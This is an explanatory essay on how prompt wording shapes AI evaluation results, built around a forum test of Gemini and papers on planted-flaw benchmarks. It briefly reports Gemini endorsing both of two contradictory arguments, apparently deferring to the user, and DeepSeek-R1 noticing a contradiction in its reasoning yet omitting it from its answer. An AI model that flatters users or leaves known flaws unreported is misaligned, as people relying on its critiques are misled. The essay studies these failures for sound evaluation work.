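# How the wording of an evaluation prompt changes what a model appears able to do

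## A test of causal reasoning and the terms needed to discuss it

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written input, called the prompt. Most of what people know about what these models can do comes from prompting them and judging the answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. The wording of the prompt is part of every such test. Rewording it may change the score even though the model is the same, and it is then hard to say what the score measured.

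A small, informal test on the discussion forum LessWrong ran into most of this difficulty. It dates from about September 2025, when newspapers were reporting on toxic fumes in aircraft cabins. Most airliners draw cabin air from the engines, and engine oil or hydraulic fluid can get into that supply, according to Brown (2026), a legal article on the problem. Crew members have reported dizziness and headaches soon after exposure, and lasting neurological trouble after repeated exposure. The alleged illness is called aerotoxic syndrome.

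### Four ways of asking

A forum member wrote an argument that chronic exposure (small doses over a long time), not acute exposure (a large dose at once), caused the brain injuries. The member asked Gemini, Google's language model, to evaluate the reasoning, and Gemini praised it without reservation. The member then changed only "chronic" to "acute" and submitted the statement in a new conversation, and Gemini praised that version too.

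From this point, the author also changed the request. In the next prompt, the author told Gemini that this was a test of AI reasoning with two versions of the same text, one containing reasoning that experts endorsed and the other containing flawed reasoning. Gemini endorsed both versions. When told to work out for itself which version it had been given, it described how well the text's style fitted a high-quality reasoning process, again for both versions. Style was a poor guide because replacing one word barely changes the style of a text.

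In the last rewording, the author asked how the specific conclusion followed from the evidence and disclosed that one of the two versions had its main conclusion swapped. One saved prompt of this kind also included an instruction to ignore whether the argument sounded plausible. Gemini now set out the evidence and the conclusion separately, which is a reasonable first step, and then asserted that the conclusion followed from the evidence. It did at least give a reason in the one answer the author posted, which was to the acute version. It argued that if low-level exposure throughout the cabin were to blame, the numbers of injured passengers and injured crew should be much closer together, especially given how much some passengers fly.

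Another participant suggested presenting the text as the work of someone the user dislikes and asking for "the most important flaws". This wording tells the model how the user feels about the writer, an effect discussed in a later section, and also broadens the question. The test's author had found similar prompts useful before, but replied that asking for "important flaws" covered much more than the capability being tested. A model could fairly criticize the lack of exposure measurements without ever considering whether the evidence points to chronic or acute exposure.

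### How much the exchange can bear

The test involved few runs of a single model, a version of Gemini that the author did not specify. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the author overwrote some prompts while regenerating answers, leaving only two, and never posted the full statement in the thread, although another participant asked for it.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls it anecdotal to judge a model this way, by asking it a few questions and forming an impression. A model that catches a certain flaw in half of all attempts will still miss it three times in a row in one case out of eight. In general, n misses in a row rule out, at the usual 5 percent level, only success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 63 percent for three misses and about 10 percent for thirty. The formula assumes independent attempts with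 the same prompt. In the cabin-fumes test the author changed the prompt along the way, so the misses rule out even less than the formula suggests. Thirty runs on one text would also be weak evidence of how the model does on other texts.

Without a version number, readers can also mistake a result from one model, with particular settings on a particular day, for a result about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it explains how the testers drew those capabilities out. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through intermediate steps before they answer), only 21.2 percent disclosed whether reasoning was switched on or off. Only 18.4 percent of all the full-text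 papers gave the date of the evaluation. The forum post therefore leaves out details that most of these papers also omit. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the evaluations, so they do not show that any particular failure would disappear with a newer model or better settings. But Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro by May 2026, so readers can't use the forum member's 2025 test to judge what Gemini does now.

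### Was it a mistake to endorse both versions?

Gemini's approval of two opposite conclusions looks like an error of reasoning, since they cannot both be right. Whether it was one depends on the evidence and on how strong a claim the statement made about it.

*AnnaSalamon's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gives some idea of the evidence. It began with a question about how dangerous the fumes are. A commenter noted that two doctors quoted in the press had each seen about 100 crew members and one passenger with fume-related brain injuries. Chronic exposure would explain this, because crew breathe cabin air for many more hours than almost any passenger. But rare, concentrated bursts of fumes would also explain it if they happen where or when only crew are present, such as during aircraft tests. The commenter concluded that the exposure was either chronic or specific to certain places and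 times. This may not be the argument Gemini saw, but it shows that a natural piece of evidence on the subject can fit both conclusions.

Probability makes the point more precise. Write C for chronic exposure, A for acute exposure and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives

P(C | E) / P(A | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | A)] × [P(C) / P(A)].

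The evidence favours C over A only if the first ratio on the right is greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the imbalance between crew and passengers has a probability of 0.6 under either kind of exposure and 0.1 if the injuries have nothing to do with fumes, and that all three explanations start out equally likely. After the evidence, chronic and acute exposure each stand at about 46 percent and the third explanation at about 8 percent. The evidence supports both chronic and acute exposure but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

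So a model that approves of "this evidence supports chronic exposure" and, in a separate conversation, of "this evidence supports acute exposure" may be right both times. But if the statement said that the cause was chronic *rather than* acute exposure, as its author summarised it, then approving of both it and its reverse is inconsistent whatever the evidence was. In the posted answer, Gemini does compare the two explanations, and it treats the imbalance as evidence against chronic exposure. The case for faulty reasoning would be much stronger than two approving verdicts can make it if the author had also posted an answer in which Gemini treated the same imbalance as evidence against acute exposure.

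There is also no settled medical answer to check against, because aerotoxic syndrome remains contested, as Brown reports. According to the prompt, experts endorsed one version, but the author describes the original as their own reasoning, and nothing in the thread indicates that an expert had approved it.

### Capability, measured performance and elicitation

The forum member wanted to know about a *capability*. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may show an ability to reason about causes under one set of conditions and not under another. Here, a capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, as distinct from what it did on one occasion. *Measured performance* is the score that a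 model gets with a given prompt, set of items and scoring rule. The forum member had only a very small measurement of performance.

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished human speakers' competence (their underlying capacity) from their performance (how that capacity comes out on a particular occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a test of false belief, in which the subject must keep track of what someone wrongly thinks. A model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions of the text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical essay on whether language models have minds, argues that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capability, because extra demands of the task can make a model perform below its competence. In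 the cabin-fumes test, one possible extra demand was having to contradict the user by finding fault with the reasoning. Neither of the two surviving prompts presents the reasoning as the user's own, but a model may assume that a submitted argument is the user's.

Success would have been just as hard to interpret. If Gemini had rejected the acute version and accepted the chronic one, it might have followed the inference and found it flawed. Or it might have learned from its training data that people usually discuss the illness in terms of repeated exposure, and accepted the familiar claim without checking the evidence.

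The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if someone looks for the conditions under which the model succeeds; otherwise it can excuse any failure. Looking for those conditions is called *elicitation*, and it involves choosing prompts, examples and settings to get a model to show a capability it has. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, treats elicitation as a separate discipline. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. According to AISI, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

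By that standard, the forum member's rewordings were a modest attempt at elicitation. They failed, but they changed only the instructions, so most of the usual methods remain untried. How hard an evaluator should try depends on the question, though. AISI looks for the upper limit of what a model can do because a skilled attacker might reach it. Someone who pastes an argument into a chat window and asks for an opinion is better served by knowing how the model responds to a plain request. The first two answers are direct evidence of that, though two is a small sample.

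### Construct validity

Even if the forum member had run the test a thousand times, named the model and kept every prompt, readers could still question whether the test measured causal reasoning. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from answers to questions.

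*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, meet this requirement. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences. They split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task meant to require it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim its creators base on the score. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

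Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In 61.2 percent, the phenomenon being measured combined several abilities. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of .524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the gaps are too wide for reviewer disagreement to explain.

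Two of Bean and colleagues' recommendations to benchmark designers apply directly to the cabin-fumes test. They advise measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", and testing its components separately where it has any. To judge whether the conclusion follows, Gemini had to pick out the evidence, know how chronic exposure differs from acute, work out what to expect from each, compare the two, and be willing to say that the argument failed. Its posted answer suggests that it could do the first. An evaluator could check the others one at a time, for example by asking what ratio of injured crew to injured passengers to expect under each hypothesis, without presenting an argument to approve or reject.

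More data does not give a test construct validity. Kearns suggests that many separate measurements should improve an estimate of a capability even when each has its problems. This is right for errors that vary from test to test, but averaging does not remove an error common to all of them. In Kearns's own results, for example, standard statistical models from psychology extracted a common factor from a large set of benchmark scores, and that factor was mostly a proxy for the size of the language model. Similarly, putting a thousand arguments about cabin fumes to a model that tends not to contradict its user would give a very precise measurement of that tendency.

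### Planted flaws and clean controls

The forum member did have one sound idea, which was to make a known change to a text and see whether the model noticed. A *planted flaw* is an error that an evaluator inserts on purpose, so as to know what there is to find. A *clean control* is the same kind of text without the planted flaw, and it serves to show how often the model reports errors that are not there. Two rates follow:

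- hit rate = flawed texts in which the model reports the planted flaw ÷ all flawed texts
- false-alarm rate = clean controls in which the model reports an error ÷ all clean controls

An evaluator needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a test has 40 flawed texts and 40 clean ones. A model that approves of every text scores 0 percent on both rates. A model that calls every conclusion unsupported scores 100 percent on both, if the planted flaw is an unsupported conclusion. Neither model can tell the flawed texts from the clean ones, but an evaluator who looked only at the flawed texts would think the second model excellent. A model that reports the planted flaw in 30 of the flawed texts and finds fault with 6 of the clean ones has a hit rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, so it is evidently responding to something in the texts.

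In the cabin-fumes test the acute version was supposed to carry the planted flaw and the chronic version was supposed to be the clean control. That works only if the original argument was sound. What Gemini's two endorsements amount to depends on facts about the statement that the thread does not settle:

| What the evidence supports | Chronic version | Acute version | Endorsing both is |
|---|---|---|---|
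| Chronic over acute | sound | flawed | one correct approval, one miss |
| Acute over chronic | flawed | sound | one miss, one correct approval |
| Neither over the other; each version claims that its cause beats the rival | flawed | flawed | two misses |
| Neither over the other; each version claims only that its cause fits the evidence | sound | sound | two correct approvals |

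## What a request for the most important flaws asks a model to do

The forum participant who suggested asking Gemini for "the most important flaws" was proposing a *broad critique prompt*, a request to find flaws without saying which kind. Suppose an evaluator makes that request about an argument on cabin fumes. The planted flaw is that the author concludes in favour of acute exposure from injury figures that fit chronic exposure just as well. To get credit, the model has to do five things:

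1. search the text and bring together the passages that matter, here the injury figures and a conclusion that may come several paragraphs later;
2. detect the problem, by working out what figures each kind of exposure would produce;
3. judge how important the problem is beside the text's other weaknesses, such as a lack of exposure measurements;
4. decide how many problems to report, since "the most important flaws" could mean two or ten;
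5. express the objection so that a grader recognises it as the planted flaw.

Judging importance and choosing a number together settle whether a detected flaw gets into the answer, so they can share a term. Let S mean that the search succeeds, D that the model detects the flaw, R that it reports the flaw, and G that the grader recognises it. If credit requires all four, then

P(credit) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(R | S, D) × P(G | S, D, R),

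where the bar means "given". Each factor is the chance of getting through one stage after getting through the earlier ones. Modest losses mount up: a model with an 80 percent chance at every stage gets credit only 41 percent of the time.

A request for the most important flaws can make a model that is worse at detecting flaws score higher than a better one, as an invented example shows. The example assumes a grader that makes no mistakes, and it counts a failed search as a failure to detect. Model A detects the flaw in 80 percent of texts and ranks it in its top three 40 percent of those times. Model B detects it in 50 percent of texts and ranks it in its top three 90 percent of those times. If the evaluator reads only the top three, A scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent and B scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent. The evaluator also cannot work out the detection rates from these scores, because A's 32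 percent would fit any detection rate from 32 to 100 percent.

B is the better choice for someone who wants only three good objections, but that doesn't show that B is better at telling whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

### Scientific papers with known errors

The largest tests of this kind use scientific papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They asked ten models to list every error in each paper, with its location and a description. A report earned credit only if the location matched and another model agreed that the description referred to the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1 percent of the known errors, but only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported matched a known error.

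The models were free to list every flaw they found, so ranking can't explain many of these misses. In one withdrawn mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to the one section that the real gap did not affect.

Newer models do much better, though it is hard to say by how much. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them in a single call. They compare this with o3's 21.1 percent, but o3 got that score on all 91 errors. Of those, 27 were duplicated figures, and o3 found none of them. Their grader was also more lenient, since it accepted any logically equivalent description.

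A fairer comparison is between two ways of using the same model. Google's tool divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and merges the results. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 89.7 percent of the same errors under the same grader. So the single call missed ten errors that the model could help find as part of the tool. The comparison doesn't count the mistaken objections that came with them.

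*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a request for the most important flaws, because it asked models for a ranking. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main claims of machine learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference, then altered each paper's text to undermine one of its claims, which produced 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then read the altered papers and returned up to ten suspect excerpts each, the most significant first. An error counted as found within the first *k* answers if one of the first *k* excerpts matched an affected passage. The last column below divides the first column of results by the third.

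| Model | Found at k = 1 | Found at k = 3 | Found at k = 10 | Mean number of excerpts | Share of found errors ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 | 23% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 | 33% |

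Grok 4 and DeepSeek behave rather like the invented models. Grok leads on the first answer, they tie on the first three, and DeepSeek is well ahead on the first ten. An evaluator could honestly report either as the better critic by choosing *k*. DeepSeek's lead on ten doesn't show that it detects more problems, because Grok usually stopped at four or five excerpts and may have left out problems it had detected.

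The ranking itself looks weak. Of the errors GPT 5 found, it ranked fewer than a quarter first. Shuffling its eight or nine excerpts would have put about 12 percent first, though that figure is rough because several excerpts can match one error. Some of the excerpts ranked above these errors may also have pointed to genuine flaws in the original papers.

The scoring seems sound. Human annotators judged 57 of 58 sampled errors valid, and the automatic scoring agreed closely with theirs (an alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Xi and colleagues threw out easy errors, including those a model had written itself and could find when told the paper contained an error. About 39 percent of Gemini's errors and 7 percent of GPT 5's survived this filter. GPT 5's score of 39.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it would find in ordinary flawed papers.

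### Which step fails

A model can leave out an error because it didn't find it. Son and colleagues selected 48 SPOT errors that a reader could find from the text alone, and tested models on them with and without the papers' figures. GPT-4.1 found 0.5 percent of the errors with the figures and 8.4 percent without them. The errors were the same, but there was less to look through. o3 found fewer without the figures, falling from 34.6 to 25.7 percent, perhaps because it had been using them to understand the papers.

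Sometimes the evidence of a flaw is in another document. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a system that retrieves and reads cited papers found 46.7 percent of 45 planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 26.7 percent. This advantage disappeared in machine learning papers. A knowledgeable reader could reject more of the errors there without opening the cited paper (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics). But that accounts for only about a quarter of the other systems' improvement between the two fields, so access to the cited papers does not fully explain the results.

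Selection is harder to study, because an answer normally shows only what the model chose to report. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, got round this with a reviewing system that keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads a paper, and writes its review from the log. On papers with a planted logical error, its reviews mentioned the error 27 percent of the time. They then examined 150 misses, 50 for each of three kinds of altered text:

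- Where the planted error was in a result, the system had failed to check the altered number against the table or figure in about half of the misses.
- Where it was in the conclusion, the log recorded the inconsistency in 44 percent of the misses, but the review gave priority to other weaknesses.
- Where it was in a finding, the hardest cases reversed cause and effect. There were 12 of these, and the system mentioned only three, vaguely.

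The figure for conclusions allows a rough estimate of how many noticed flaws are left out through selection. Reviews mentioned 27 percent of altered conclusions. Adding 44 percent of the remaining 73 percent gives a detection rate of about 59 percent, or between 49 and 69 percent given the small sample. The system therefore reported fewer than half of the altered conclusions it had noticed, which is close to the 40 percent invented for Model A. But this was a small model trained to write conference reviews, and larger models may be better at choosing which flaws to report.

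Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, seem to show the opposite, that reviewers rank flaws well but find few of them. They compared human reviewers with five automated ones on 600 papers. Human reviews contained 31.1 percent of the known critical flaws, and reviews from a system called CycleReviewer contained 22.3 percent. Both scored about 0.97 out of 1 for putting critical flaws before minor ones.

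That score is less impressive than it looks. It gives a critical flaw weight 2 and a minor flaw weight 1, divides each weight by log₂(position + 1), adds them up, and divides the total by that of the ideal order. Take a review with one critical and one minor flaw in the wrong order:

(1/log₂2 + 2/log₂3) ÷ (2/log₂2 + 1/log₂3) = 2.26 ÷ 2.63 ≈ 0.86.

A review that lists flaws in exactly the reverse order still scores 0.86, and one that puts three critical flaws after three minor ones would score about 0.82. The score covers only flaws that appear in the review. A flaw that the reviewer noticed but left out counts as not found, so PRISM's low figures for finding flaws may partly reflect poor choices about which flaws to include.

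Some misses are harder to classify. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models that had to accept or reject definitions, some of them falsified. In some cases a model raised the relevant problem in its reasoning, dismissed it and accepted the definition. The model detected the flaw if the evaluator is testing whether the right objection ever comes up, but it failed if the test is whether it can tell a sound definition from a falsified one.

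### Credit without the skill

The product of probabilities assumes that a model earns credit only by detecting the flaw. When a grader is generous, there is a second route:

P(credit) = P(D) × P(credit | D) + P(not D) × P(credit | not D).

A third model in the example, Model C, detects the flaw in only 10 percent of texts and always reports it when it does. In half of the other texts, it writes that "the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports", and the grader accepts this as a description of the planted flaw. C scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent, which is higher than both A and B. The same criticism would fit almost any argument, so C would presumably make it about clean controls too.

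A long list can have the same effect. If a paper has 40 passages and one contains the error, a model that picks ten at random will include it a quarter of the time. Xi and colleagues limited the number and length of excerpts so that a model couldn't return the whole paper. They still gave credit for the right passage without asking what was wrong with it, whereas Son and colleagues also checked the model's description of the error.

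It is practical to check a model's reasons more strictly. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,858 pairs of experimental designs, each an original and a copy with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Models saw every pair in both orders, and Anthropic's Opus 5 chose the original both times for 77.9 percent of pairs. A model choosing between two designs can easily be right by luck, so they looked at pairs where a model was right in only one order. They gave another model the explanation for the correct choice and a description of the planted flaw, and had it judge whether the explanation caught the flaw. Opus 4.6 had caught it in 92.0 percent of these cases and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 75.7 percent, so about a quarter of Haiku's correct choices in this group came without a full grasp of the flaw.

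For the cabin-fumes argument, a grader could credit only answers saying that the injury figures are equally likely under both kinds of exposure.

### From "did not report it" to "cannot detect it"

When a model leaves out a planted flaw, it is tempting to conclude that the model can't detect flaws of that kind. That conclusion needs all of these premises:

1. The text contains the flaw, and a reader could find it from the material supplied.
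2. If the model had detected the flaw, it would have included it in the answer.
3. If the answer had included the flaw, the grader would have recognised it.
4. If the model misses the flaw once, it will miss it on other attempts.
5. If the model fails with this prompt, it will fail under any suitable conditions.

The annotators' verdicts on FLAWS suggest that checking can make it fairly certain that the flaw exists, but even a carefully built test leaves some doubt. Ebadian and colleagues had graduate students and researchers with doctorates check a sample of their pairs, and estimate that 86 percent of all the pairs are valid. In the cabin-fumes test, nobody established that the acute version contained a flaw.

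A broad prompt most undermines the assumption that a model's answer will include any flaw it detected. The logs from the ProReviewer experiment show that a model can detect a flaw and leave it out. Whether the grader recognises a reported flaw depends on the scoring rule. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that one SPOT paper gave a surface area in square centimetres instead of square metres. This was apparently a real mistake, but nobody had annotated it, so the scoring rule counted the report as false.

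The number of runs also affects how many errors a model finds. In SPOT, o3 found 18.4 percent of errors in a single run and 37.8 percent in at least one of four runs. If every error had the same 18.4 percent chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56 percent. So some errors must be found fairly often and others hardly ever, and you can't tell from a single miss which kind an error is.

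The largest inference is from how a model performs with one prompt to what it can do under all suitable conditions. Google's tool found errors that a single call to the same model had missed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning about images, warns that using one question for every model and person "conflates verifier capability with prompt framing". The obvious next test is a prompt that names the kind of error to look for.

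A miss is still some evidence that a model can't detect the flaw. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to detect the flaw as often as Model A does or never to detect it. Model A would leave the flaw out of its top three 68 percent of the time, and a model without the ability would always leave it out. After one miss, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 percent to 0.68 ÷ (0.68 + 1), or about 40 percent. If the prompt had led the model to report every flaw it detected, one miss would have lowered the probability to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1), or about 17 percent. Repeating the broad prompt helps if the flaw drops out of the top three at random, but not if the model detects the flaw every time and always lists others instead.

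### The case for asking broadly

Broad prompts are still a reasonable test of criticism. Referees aren't told where a paper's errors are, and someone who asks for criticism of an argument usually doesn't know what is wrong with it. A model that finds a flaw only after a hint is of limited use to that person. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) plants contradictions in papers and tests whether automated reviewers mention them when writing an ordinary review.

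Judging importance is also a separate capability, and when a model lacks it, people have to spend time sorting its criticisms. GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective, tried using models to criticise its own research on global health programmes. One model summarised the recent literature. A second read the summary and GiveWell's analysis, with instructions to think of 20 to 30 criticisms and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers found that about 85 percent of the criticisms either rested on a misunderstanding or were unlikely to affect the conclusion, which left about two useful ones in each list of 15. The models were no help in filtering their own output, and the researchers spent around 75 minutes on each programme's list, or roughly half an hour per useful criticism.

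Yet the lists included points worth pursuing, such as whether syphilis patients catch the disease again because few of their partners get treatment. A broad prompt can turn up an objection that nobody thought to ask about. GiveWell developed its prompt by trial and error and didn't test it against another, so its figures cover only one approach. It later guessed, without systematic retesting, that the relevant share had risen to about 30 percent.

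In cases like the cabin-fumes test, defenders of broad prompts can reply that an argument fails if its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, so any competent critic should raise that flaw first. On this view, a model that detects the flaw but ranks it fifth should lose the mark. This seems right about the quality of the answer, and it is why GPT 5's ordering in FLAWS counts against the model, since the planted errors there undermined central claims. But the evaluator still can't tell whether the model misjudged the flaw or never saw it, and those failures need different remedies. The reply also holds only if the planted flaw is clearly the worst thing in the text. In the cabin-fumes test it may not be, because exposure measurements might settle whether chronic or acute exposure was to blame, and a sensible critic could well begin by pointing out that they are missing.

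An evaluator can supply the criticisms and test only how well the model judges their importance. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) does this for subjects such as philosophy and AI safety, where people rarely agree on the final answer but can often agree on whether an objection is good. The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs position texts with critiques. Experts rate each critique for centrality (how much the point it attacks matters to the position), strength (how well the attack succeeds) and correctness (whether its claims are true). They also rate clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue and overall quality.

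One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique full marks for centrality but between 0 and 0.1 for strength, because a statement that someone holds a moral belief is purely factual. A better critique points out that the moral claim comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Anthropic's Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, failing to see that the objection was wrong even though it addressed a central part of the argument.

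Strength and centrality are hard to rate separately because raters can disagree about whether a limited objection is a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main one. For one critique of an argument about approval voting, four experts gave strength ratings from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using strength and centrality only as a product.

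LMCA has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory, and LMCA makes up 60 percent of the resulting index. Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6 out of 100, against an estimated practical ceiling of about 91. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The ceiling for that part is about 85, because the experts don't fully agree with one another. So far, the LMCA part covers only how well models judge critiques supplied by someone else, and the other two tests don't ask for critiques. A high score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model would think of good critiques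 itself.

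## Telling the model what kind of error to look for

A *targeted prompt* names the kind of error, or the inference, that the model should check. For the cabin-fumes argument, it could be "Do the injury figures make acute exposure more likely than chronic exposure?" To answer this, a model doesn't have to weigh the figures against the missing exposure measurements or guess what sort of criticism the user wants. It also doesn't have to work out that the problem is with the injury figures, which may have been the hard part of the task.

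An evaluator can set the same flawed text as any of three tasks:

- *Noticing* a problem while doing something else. The prompt might be "Summarise this argument for a crew newsletter", and the model passes if it remarks that the injury figures fit both kinds of exposure.
- *Searching* for problems on request, as in "List any errors in this argument." The ranked lists that Xi and colleagues collected were answers to a search request.
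- *Checking* for a named problem, as in the question about the injury figures.

A model that notices the flaw while writing a summary can evidently work out what each kind of exposure would predict, so it would probably also pass the check. But a model that passes the check may not mention the flaw unless asked. Failing the check is the strongest evidence that a model can't do the reasoning, because little else could cause the failure. A summary that omits the flaw is almost no evidence of this, since the user only asked for a summary.

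Searching for an error is not always easier than noticing it while solving a problem, though. Suppose a word problem says in one sentence that 10 percent of a library's books are German and in another that 20 percent are, then asks how many are Spanish. Anyone who solves it has to choose between the two figures and so encounters the contradiction. A hurried search through a long document might miss such a contradiction.

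### From noticing to searching

The library problem comes from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Premise Critique Bench, or PCBench, a set of 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. Fifteen models were given each problem twice, once as it stood and once with an added instruction to check the question's premises for errors before answering and to report any. Another model judged the answers and gave credit only to those that identified the particular flaw. Answers that vaguely remarked that the question seemed odd, or worked around the error without mentioning it, received no credit.

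| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | With it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 70.2 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7% | 70.0% | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.6% | 59.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.8% | 61.8% | 37.0 |
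| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% | 34.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 26.8% | 57.2% | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 32.4% | 60.5% | 28.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2% | 53.5% | 26.3 |

The instruction raised the average from 25.6 to 66.3 percent and changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V3 fell from first to eighth, while o4-mini rose from last to second.

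PCBench contains four kinds of flaw in equal numbers. Without the instruction, models did best when one premise directly contradicted another, and DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55 percent of these flaws. They did worse when a statement contradicted something the premises jointly imply, and worse again when a worked solution contained an error but the user asked about a different step. They did worst when they had to complete a half-finished solution that contained an error. Li and colleagues give rates by kind of flaw only for the problems without the instruction, so we don't know how much the instruction changes the rate for each kind. The effect may well vary, because the instruction mentions the question's premises, while half of the flaws are in solutions, which a model that took the instruction literally wouldn't need to check.

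Some of the models had detected flaws that they didn't report. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but a few sentences later the amount is 182 yards, which is half the skein. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly considered the contradiction in its reasoning, settled on 182 yards, and gave an answer that didn't mention it. Output lengths suggest that this was common. On the easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 produced an average of 956 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for sound problems and 2,590 for flawed ones. With the instruction to check, the average for flawed problems fell to 1,014. The drop is consistent with the model having already noticed the flaws without the instruction and reporting them once it was told to check, though contradictory problems may also take longer to solve.

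Li and colleagues never gave the instruction with the problems that had no flaws, so their experiment doesn't show how often it would lead a model to report flaws that aren't there.

The same group has since moved on to questions with pictures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions of 12 kinds. No prompt told the models to check for errors, so MMPCBench measures only noticing. On average the models pointed out 33.2 percent of the flaws, but the kind of flaw made a great difference:

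| Kind of flaw | Average share pointed out |
|---|---|
| Nobody could answer the question from the material | 71.4% |
| The picture belongs to an unrelated subject | 56.9% |
| The text contradicts itself | 39.0% |
| The text contradicts the picture | 30.7% |
| The wording is ambiguous | 15.7% |
| Two pictures contradict each other | 12.4% |

Models were most likely to notice flaws that stopped them from doing the task, which is a reason to choose the task for a noticing test carefully. A model can easily summarise the cabin-fumes argument whether or not its conclusion follows, so it could miss the flaw when summarising but notice it when asked to estimate the risk to a frequent flyer.

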